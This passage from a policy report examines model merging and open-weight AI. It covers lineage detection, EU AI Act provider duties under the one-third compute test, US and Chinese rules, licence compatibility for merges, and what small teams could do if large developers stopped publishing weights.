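Other kinds of descent leave less evidence. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built by stacking layers. It can't detect distillation at all, because a distilled model inherits no weights. A determined person can also disguise a model's weights. *Spanner* (2026) proposes a way to measure how closely models are related even if their designs and vocabularies differ.

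Developers could instead put a hidden mark in a model before publishing it. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging can each make current marks undetectable. They read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of a method for tracing derivatives.

### What outsiders can find

Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute that outsiders could start only because the models' weights were public. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It measured how widely the weights in each layer spread around their average, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying Qwen, and the group's analysis later disappeared from its public page. The correlation doesn't settle whether Huawei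 copied Qwen, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the analysis during the dispute. They designed their own tool so that anyone can repeat its comparisons.

Tse and colleagues argue more broadly that openness helps oversight. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, test a model with the same tools that attackers would use, and study its internal workings, which an API doesn't expose. More people can take part, including regulators and civil society groups. Closed models also benefit because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), their developers often adopt safety practices that others worked out on open-weight models.

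Most of this attention goes to well-known models. Finding a flaw in Qwen may help thousands of derivatives if their makers hear about it, but few researchers will test an obscure merge for flaws of its own. Outsiders can also find some problems without access to the weights, as they did with GPT-4o.

Published weights let outsiders compare versions that a hosting company would normally keep private. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve variants of OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, gave unsafe answers less often than the other variants. The researchers then tested whether further safety training could reduce unsafe answers without switching off a model's reasoning. They could try this without the developer's permission, and anyone who merges OLMo 3 models can check which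 variant they are starting from.

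## What rules apply to someone who publishes a merged model?

Suppose a student in Portugal merges three fine-tunes of the same seven-billion-weight base model and puts the result on Hugging Face for free. The student probably has no duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because merging takes too little computation to count as making a new model. California's and New York's laws cover only developers of far larger models, and China's rules mainly cover companies that offer AI services to the public. The rules most likely to bind the student are the licences of the three parent models.

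### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

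The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change another developer's model to become the provider of the modified model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that this leaves unclear whether some modified models are regulated at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an answer. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

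Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model trained on 18 trillion tokens. If the student's base model was trained on the same amount of text, its training took:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²³ operations

The base is therefore well above the threshold. An older base such as Llama 2 7B, at 8.4 × 10²² operations, falls just short. The threshold is only an indicator, so a model below it still counts if it is unusually versatile, and one above it doesn't count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

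Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The uploader, not the repository, is then the provider. However, the legal definition also requires commercial activity, so a student who shares a merge as a hobby may fall outside these rules. A start-up that publishes one to attract customers is probably covered.

The European Commission treats someone who modifies another developer's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses computation as the indicator:

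training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

For the student's base, the threshold is 2.5 × 10²³ operations, the amount needed to train it on another six trillion tokens. If the student can't find out or estimate how much computation the base took, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels and expects the test to matter more as people use more computation to modify models.

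### Whether the parents' training counts

The one-third test compares a modification with a single original model, but a merge has several parents. The guidelines don't explain how to apply the test to merging. One approach is to treat the first parent as the original and the other two as material the student added to it. The result then depends on how much of their training counts as part of the modification:

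| What counts as the modification | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The merge itself | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 4 trillion times lower |
| A search for settings as large as Sakana AI's | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 60,000 times lower |
| Fine-tuning the other two parents on 100 million tokens each | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 30,000 times lower |
| All training behind the other two parents, counting the shared base twice | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 times higher |

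Only the last reading would make the student a provider. It is hard to defend because it counts the pretraining that produced the original model as a modification of that model. The Commission chose the threshold because it expects a modification that large to change the model significantly and use a lot of new data, but the student's merge uses no new data.

The guidelines do mention merging in their annex, which explains how to estimate a model's cumulative training compute. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if this figure is above 10²⁵ operations. A developer who merges or averages weights must include the computation that trained those weights, but a developer who distils a stronger model doesn't have to include the computation that trained it.

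The annex doesn't specify whether pretraining shared by several parents counts once or several times, which could matter for large models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A merge of two of its fine-tunes would stay below the systemic-risk threshold if the shared pretraining counted once, but would exceed it, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, if it counted twice. Counting it once makes more sense, since the training happened only once.

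According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, an earlier draft of the guidelines would also have made a modifier a provider if the original training and the modification together first took a model past 10²⁵ operations. They supported this rule because it would have stopped developers from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting the work between several organisations. The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers.

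The annex therefore matters mainly to companies that merge their own models, as Cohere and Meta do. The Commission treats everything a company does to its own model after pretraining, including merging, as further development of the same model. The one-third test applies only when someone else makes the change.

If the student did become a provider, the duties would cover only the modification. The mergekit configuration file would supply much of the technical documentation. The training data summary would be almost empty, because it would cover only data used in the modification. The student couldn't describe the parent models' training data if their developers had never published it.

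### The open-source exemption

Providers of some openly released models don't have to write the technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model or appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because releasing weights reveals little about either. The European Commission sets three conditions:

1. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
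2. The provider must not charge for any of this, directly or indirectly.
3. The weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public.

A licence fails the first condition if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. Restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable if they are proportionate and don't discriminate. Offering a model free to academics but charging businesses counts as making money from it, and so does requiring users to hand over personal data for anything other than security. Optional paid support is allowed.

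These conditions are less demanding than the Open Source Initiative's definition. But many merges would still fail the third condition, because the information on use must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, and few model cards on Hugging Face describe any limitations.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It exists because publishing a model's weights and architecture already gives much of the transparency that the documentation rules are meant to provide. But publishing weights doesn't test a model for dangerous capabilities or reduce the harm it could do. Providers of systemic-risk models must therefore evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, whatever the licence. Anyone who modifies such a model enough to become its provider takes on these duties too.

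### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, and require providers to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a provider with no turnover is €15 million.

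In practice the AI Office is concentrating on the largest developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with makers of the most advanced models and use its formal powers if needed. Those powers include ordering a provider to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

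Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that people who substantially modify one of these older models may have duties now, before the original developer has to provide the documentation they would need.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the changes neither suspend nor delay the duties for general-purpose models. The student's position under the one-third test has therefore not changed.

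One amendment could affect hobbyists who merge image generators. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans placing on the market AI systems intended to produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which has no compute threshold, also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification.

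The ban applies to AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface. Uploading only the weights may therefore fall outside the ban, but putting the same merge in a public image-making app could fall within it. Under the regulation, what counts as a reasonable response to reported misuse depends partly on how the provider released the system, such as through an open-source release.

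Hacker and Holweg argue that a business that substantially modifies a model should count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so may have to compensate people injured by a defect. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect the student but not a company selling the merge.

### California, New York and the federal government

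California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

The student's base model took about 1/130 of the computation set by the California threshold. Even if its pretraining were counted once for each parent, the merge would be at less than 1/40 of the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 are also far below the threshold.

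SB 53 could matter more if a developer published a model above the compute threshold. The law counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A small company that fine-tuned such a model might therefore become a frontier developer without doing much training itself. It is less clear whether merging would have the same effect, because a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model or started to train one, and merging may not count as training.

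New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, but it had no equivalent rule for merging.

The federal government has tried to limit state laws like these. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law. If Congress or the courts overturned SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the student wouldn't be affected, because neither law covers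 a merge of this size.

### China

China regulates generative AI mainly when someone offers it to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, don't apply to organisations that develop a model without offering a service to people in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory that merges models for its own research. The measures are unclear on whether publishing weights for download counts as offering a service.

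A company that puts a merged model into a public chatbot must use training data and base models from lawful sources, prevent illegal content and protect users' personal information. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content.

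These duties have no exemption based on compute, so a small company whose merge used little compute can have the same obligations as a large developer. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, companies building on someone else's base model also had to use one registered with the authorities. A start-up following that standard could not have launched a public service using a merge of unregistered foreign models.

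### The parents' licences

A licence applies however little computation a merge takes. The base model's licence normally covers all its derivatives, and the maker of each fine-tune may add further terms. The student therefore has to check up to four licences for a merge of three models:

| Type of term | Example | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | Apache 2.0, used for Mistral-7B and many Qwen models | Must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files |
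| Naming | Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 | Must begin the merge's name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama" |
| Acceptable use | Meta's and Google's lists of forbidden uses | Must follow the restrictions and pass them on |
| Commercial use | Creative Commons non-commercial licences | Can't use the merge, or let others use it, mainly for profit |
| Size of user | Meta's limit of 700 million monthly users | Can't give larger companies permission that Meta has reserved |

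Different license terms can be compatible. If one parent's license requires attribution and another's forbids commercial use, the student can satisfy both by crediting the makers and publishing the merge for non-commercial use only. Restrictions therefore tend to accumulate, and one restrictive license can limit the whole merge.

Sakana AI had to release its merged Japanese mathematics model under Microsoft's research licence because one of the models it merged, WizardMath, came with that licence. It also made a second version with a different mathematics model in place of WizardMath and released it under Apache 2.0.

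Some licence terms conflict. The Creative Commons licences BY-SA and BY-NC-SA both require anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same licence or a compatible one. BY-SA allows commercial use but BY-NC-SA forbids it, so no single licence can satisfy both. If two of the student's parent models had these licences, the safest options would be to get permission from one of the makers, replace one of the models or keep the merge private.

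The licences also affect whether the student could use the EU's open-source exemption. A merge with a non-commercial parent wouldn't qualify, because the student can't grant commercial rights that the parent's maker withheld. A Llama derivative probably wouldn't qualify either, because Meta's licence restricts use by large companies. Choosing "Apache 2.0" on the upload form wouldn't remove either restriction, although many derivatives are listed under more permissive licences than their parents.

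Enforcement is uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, which training produces automatically. If it doesn't, a licence may work only as a contract with the person who accepted it, and a model's developer may have little power over someone who downloads a merge made from it several generations later. A business that plans to sell a product still has reason to avoid models with unclear licences, since investors and customers may ask about them.

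### What compute thresholds miss

The European and American rules spare small teams by using compute or revenue to decide who has duties. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because both are fairly easy to measure and tend to pick out the organisations with the most resources. But a developer's size is a poor guide to the risk its model poses. Compute thresholds can also miss changes that increase risk but use little compute, and developers can keep their compute just below the threshold.

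Merging is an extreme case because it takes almost no computation. Sakana AI's merged model was so much better than its parent models at math problems in Japanese that the change could count as significant for that task, yet the merge would fall far below the one-third compute threshold. A merge can also weaken safety training, as Choudhary and colleagues found when they averaged two safety-trained models, and the compute test would not distinguish that merge from a harmless one.

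In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose judging a modified model directly, by measuring how far its abilities or individual answers differ from the original's. They wrote the study for the Commission's research service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test and add a structured check for serious new risks. Someone whose modification failed the check would become a provider, however little computation the modification took.

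| Basis for the rule | Would it cover the student? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | No | Small developers can publish risky models |
| Compute used for the change | Almost certainly not | Misses cheap changes |
| Any change to the weights | Yes | Also covers thousands of harmless merges |
| Measured change in behaviour | Only if the merge behaves very differently | Needs suitable tests and a choice of parent to compare with |
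| Compute plus a risk check | Only if the check finds a serious risk | Depends on the student's judgement |

A home computer could run a short behavioural test on the student's merge. Choosing questions that reveal dangerous behaviour is harder, and the results would depend on which parent model the merge is compared with. In mathematics, for example, the merge might differ greatly from a Japanese-language parent but only slightly from a mathematics-focused one.

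### Relying on the base model's developer

The main defence of the current rules is that duties on the base developer already deal with most of the risk. Most merges add little to what the base can do, so if its developer has checked it for dangerous capabilities, a typical merge probably has few new ones. Hacker and Holweg argue for regulating the original developer on economic grounds, because it can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost and one organisation then has to act instead of a thousand.

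The European Commission reasons similarly in its guidelines, saying that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the risk. This implies that the provider should be able to anticipate smaller modifications, presumably including ordinary merges, when it assesses the model.

This argument works best for systemic-risk models, because only their providers have to assess and reduce such risks. The developer of the student's base has documentation and copyright duties, but the general-purpose rules don't require it to test for dangerous capabilities. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 both fall below 10²⁵ operations, so their developers wouldn't automatically have to do this testing either. The Commission can still designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

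The gap probably matters little for catastrophic risks from a seven-billion-weight merge, because models of that size are far behind the frontier. It matters more for ordinary failures, such as a medical merge that has lost half of a safety correction. The base developer can't test every combination that strangers might make, and the student who can test this one usually has no duty to. Anyone who uses the merge for a high-risk purpose may have duties, but they would have to find the fault themselves.

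## What happens to small teams if large developers stop publishing weights?

The student in Portugal could make a merge because a company had published a base model and three other people had published fine-tunes of it. No law obliges any of them to publish the next version. If every large developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the student could still use and merge the models already on disk, since nobody can recall them. But a merge recombines abilities that the models it combines already have, and most of those abilities came from the base model. The student's models would improve little while the developers' own models kept improving.

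### How fast a frozen base falls behind

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. After a year without new open-weight releases, the lag would be 458 days, or about fifteen months. The lag would grow less if only Chinese developers stopped. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date, so if American developers went on publishing models about that far behind, the lag would settle at around six months instead of three.

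Small teams could make some of the missing improvements themselves. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, raised Qwen2.5 32B's score on graduate-level science questions by 15 points, compared with the 27 points that newer models of its size gained in ten months. A team with an old base model could do the same, as long as it could still get answers from a stronger model. The team probably couldn't repeat a gain that large every year, because much of it came from teaching the model to reason at length for the first time.

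If large developers stopped publishing weights, merging would become easier in one respect. Existing fine-tunes normally merge poorly with those built on a newer release. Without new releases, people would keep fine-tuning the last good base, producing more compatible models. The benefit would run out fairly soon, though, because extra specialist models add little to a merge after the first five or six.

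### Why companies publish weights

A company can profit from giving a model away if the free model raises demand for something else it sells. Nvidia sells the chips that most open-weight models run on, so it gains when more organisations run their own models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, stresses the benefits to customers, who can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single provider. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a similar strategy more critically, arguing that Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the services around them and profit from the resulting dependence, much as Huawei did with telecoms equipment.

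Sharma's explanation fits Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, better than it fits start-ups such as Moonshot AI. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that start-ups publish weights partly to attract investors and staff. They also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model, so they lose less than OpenAI would by letting other companies host the current one. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) adds that Chinese models are much cheaper to train than American ones, so their developers give away a smaller investment than it may seem.

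Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese government support played a substantial role in the success of the country's open-weight models, but they see no guarantee that this support will continue.

OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models and keep their best ones closed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Google publishes Gemma and sells access to Gemini. Releasing some models this way wins over developers who need to run a model on their own machines, without giving away the main product. Small teams get a usable base model, but the company decides how far it lags behind the closed ones and could stop publishing without losing much.

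A company's reasons for publishing weights can change quickly. Alibaba released the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is commercial, because a cloud provider has the machines to serve users itself and wants them as customers for its other services. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its largest models, but like Moonshot AI, it now seeks a share of the revenue from outside companies that host them. That condition would probably disqualify the licence from the EU's open-source exemption, which excludes models that providers charge people to use.

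Safety is another reason to withhold weights. Nvidia accepts in its letter that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". As models improve, fewer of the strongest ones will clearly lack such capabilities.

### Meta's Muse models

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this didn't undercut the company's revenue because Meta's business wasn't selling access to models. Meta then reorganised its AI laboratories, spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, and introduced a new model family called Muse. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes Muse Spark, the first of the family, as the first Meta model without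 open weights. According to *Life After Llama*, the closed release worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

Meta partly reversed course within months. It published the small model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and a much larger one, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* lists which models are open:

| Model | Weights | Disk space for one copy at 16 bits per weight |
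|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Closed, available through Meta's API | – |
| Muse Spark | Closed, available through Meta's API | – |
| Muse Spark Open (816 billion weights) | Open | 1.6 terabytes |
| Muse Glimmer (30 billion weights) | Open | 60 gigabytes |

Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay alongside Glimmer. He argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that American open models were critical to challenging Chinese ones, and he asked Washington for support. But Meta now sells access to models, so the reason Zuckerberg gave in 2024 for publishing weights no longer holds. Meta's policy has moved closer to OpenAI's and Google's.

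Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Muse Spark Open can run on a top-end Apple desktop computer. Few small teams could merge models of that size, so the smaller Muse Glimmer 30B matters more to them. Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger Muse model and, according to Hugging Face (2026), released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* reports that Glimmer mostly beats Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on Meta's own benchmarks but scores slightly below it on an independent index.

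If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, a team could switch to Glimmer without losing much capability, but it would lose the large stock of Qwen fine-tunes because they can't normally be merged with a Muse model. Developers who built on Llama have the same problem.

### Whether China will restrict releases

Chinese developers supply most of the strongest open-weight models, so small teams elsewhere depend partly on decisions in Beijing. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness" in AI and, in the same speech, for security and control. Webster reads this as a tension that the government hasn't resolved. The government can stop companies from publishing weights, so it evidently judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

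Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to change that judgement, because Chinese internet users face identity checks and surveillance, models have some political restrictions trained into their weights, and running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Hacking is a more plausible risk. A Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could help criminals or foreign governments attack Chinese systems, and a disaster traced to it would damage China's reputation. But Mythos found serious flaws when used by an expert team with Anthropic's computing power. Webster leaves open whether any attackers have the skill, hardware and motive to attack China and lack only a better model.

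A demonstration that a model could help make a biological weapon might also alarm officials. They could require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals, without banning open releases.

Finally, Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months, so Chinese officials can expect the Americans to run into new dangers first. This argument weakens as the lag shrinks, and by one measure the lag was down to about three months in early December. Webster expects Chinese officials to step in only when risks they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

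### The October draft

Chinese officials were already considering limits when Webster wrote. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release.

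On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the proposals would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The AI proposals cover top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that they would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

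Leonhard Xu, a consultant cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), expects that companies could still export restricted technology in most cases. But export licensing suits a sale to a known buyer much better than a free download, which is available in every country at once.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers restricted models deployed abroad but exempts access through an API. Foreign teams could therefore pay to use a restricted model, but they couldn't merge it or fine-tune it with their own methods.

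The cyber provisions fit Webster's view that hacking was a plausible trigger. The provision on top-ranked models goes further, though it would apply mainly to models too large for most small teams to merge. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* likewise predicts tiered rules, and small models would presumably face the lightest ones. Companies also kept publishing weights while the ministries were taking comments on the draft. Moonshot AI, for example, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

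That October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* about what the draft means for countries that want control over their own AI. He thinks it may signal a shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. CNAS's own figures suggest that such a shift would affect some users much more than others. Its report *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) tracks 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. Most of the model projects that disclose a base are fine-tunes of foreign open-weight models, but three-fifths of those bases are American, and Chinese models appear in only six countries.

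If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, it would hurt hobbyists and university groups more than national projects, because more than two-thirds of new language-model derivatives on Hugging Face are built on Qwen. National projects most often build on Llama, so Meta's change of direction may already have affected more of them than the Chinese draft would.

### Public computing

If large developers stopped publishing weights, a small team could try to train its own base model on public computing resources. The United States has been building a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give academics computing time, data and software. The task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot that began in January 2024 instead relied on contributions from government agencies and companies, which were divided among hundreds of projects.

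The European Union's AI factories are supercomputing centres that give start-ups and small companies free time. One of their schemes awards up to 50,000 chip-hours. At the rate assumed earlier for a data-centre chip, this allows:

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁴ operations per second = 1.8 × 10²² operations

A grant of this size is about a fifth of what it takes to pretrain a seven-billion-weight model on two trillion tokens. It is also enough for more than 4,000 fine-tunes on 100 million tokens each. A team could use it to train all the specialists it might want to merge, but not to pretrain a replacement for the base model they share.

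Governments could give a few groups far more computing time. CNAS found that 80% of new national projects in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres, so public capacity is growing. To produce a competitive base model with that capacity, a government would have to refuse most applicants and back one team for months.

### Fully open models

Some non-profit and public groups already pretrain base models and publish the weights, data and code. The table compares their computing needs with those of commercial models. The figures for Olmo and Apertus are calculated at six operations per weight per token, and those for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

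| Model or resource | Operations |
|---|---|
| 50,000 chip-hours at an EU AI factory | 1.8 × 10²² |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, 2025) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 chips for one year | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

The Allen Institute for AI put the cost of chip time for Olmo 3 32B at about $2.75 million. It reported that the reasoning version came close to Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba had released seven months earlier and trained on about six times as much text. For a team that needs a model of this size, Olmo can replace a commercial base. The institute also publishes intermediate checkpoints, which outsiders can average in ways they can't with Qwen. But Olmo's developers trained it partly on answers from Qwen models, so if commercial developers stopped publishing weights, the next Olmo would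 lose some of the models that generate its training data.

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus. The Swiss AI Initiative behind it began with more than 10 million chip-hours and 20 million Swiss francs. By the calculation in the table, the 70-billion-weight version took almost twice as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, yet it is a weaker general model. Its developers prioritised honouring website owners' requests to keep their text out of AI training and covering more than 1,000 languages. They also used a design that runs every weight for every token, which takes more computation than DeepSeek's routed experts.

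CNAS says that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. These models can still be good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model did better than Meta's Llama Scout. Llama Scout might have done as well if it had been fine-tuned for the same job, but the canton got an adequate model that no foreign company controls.

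More governments are choosing this route because they fear losing access to foreign models. In an earlier version of the CNAS data, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found 40 model projects that disclosed their method. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 built on an open-weight base, and four did both. Chinese open-weight models are the easiest alternative for European countries, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically would only replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones.

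### The ATOM Project

Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in August 2025 while working at the Allen Institute for AI. He proposed that the United States should have at least one lab with 10,000 or more leading chips devoted to open models. At the rental price used earlier for Llama 2, 10,000 chips would cost about $160 million a year. Even at the cautious speed assumed in the table, they could perform almost ten times the computation used for DeepSeek-V3 in a year, though much of it would have to go to experiments.

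Public funding has been smaller. That same month, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded the Allen Institute $152 million in money and equipment for a five-year programme of open models for science. This is about $30 million a year, or a fifth of the cost of Lambert's chips.

Companies have since met part of the project's aim without public money, with releases such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Muse Spark Open. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) still argues that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A laboratory like the one Lambert proposed could come closer than any other option here to replacing a commercial supplier. Its funders could lose interest, as companies can, but its published data and code would let another group continue the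 work.

### Joint training

Small groups could also share the work of building a model. In July 2025 the Allen Institute and its partners published FlexOlmo, a method that lets organisations train parts of one model without showing each other their data:

1. Everyone starts from the same model, trained on public text.
2. Each organisation copies part of every layer to make a new expert, and trains the copy on its own data. The public expert and the rest of the model stay fixed, so each new expert learns to work alongside the same partner.
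3. Each organisation hands over its finished expert and a list of numbers, r, that describes the kind of text the expert suits.
4. A coordinator puts the experts side by side in one model, with no further training.

For each token, the model compares its internal signal, x, with every expert's list. It picks the best matches and adds up their outputs:

output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + …

Here E₁(x) is the first expert's output, and its share p₁ increases with r₁·x. Unlike task arithmetic or TIES, the method never averages the experts' weights, so one expert's changes can't cancel another's. An organisation can also withdraw later by having the coordinator delete its expert.

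The researchers combined the public expert with seven specialists in a model with 37 billion weights, which uses 20 billion of them for each token. Across 31 tests, adding specialists improved the public model's scores by 41% on average, in relative terms. The method beat earlier ways of merging models by about 10%. However, one research team prepared all seven datasets to imitate private ones, so the experiment didn't test whether real hospitals or publishers would cooperate. The combined model also needs about three times as much computation per token as the seven-billion-weight model it was built from.

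FlexOlmo could replace much of what a team now gets by merging strangers' fine-tunes, and its experts are designed to work together. A company or laboratory would still have to pretrain the shared model. A group of universities could start from Olmo. If the Allen Institute stopped releasing models, they could use Olmo's data and code to train a successor, but they would need a few million dollars' worth of chip time.

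## Should governments restrict the release of powerful weights?

Universities that trained their own base model would still need to be free to publish it. Neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. But in July 2026 American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and more than 200 companies eventually signed a letter opposing limits on open models. For a team that merges small models, the design of a restriction matters more than whether one exists. Mandatory tests for the most capable new base models would barely affect the team, while a rule covering every derivative could stop the team from publishing.

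### American policy before July 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024. It looked at models with at least tens of billions of weights and asked how much risk publication adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and maintain the ability to act on it.

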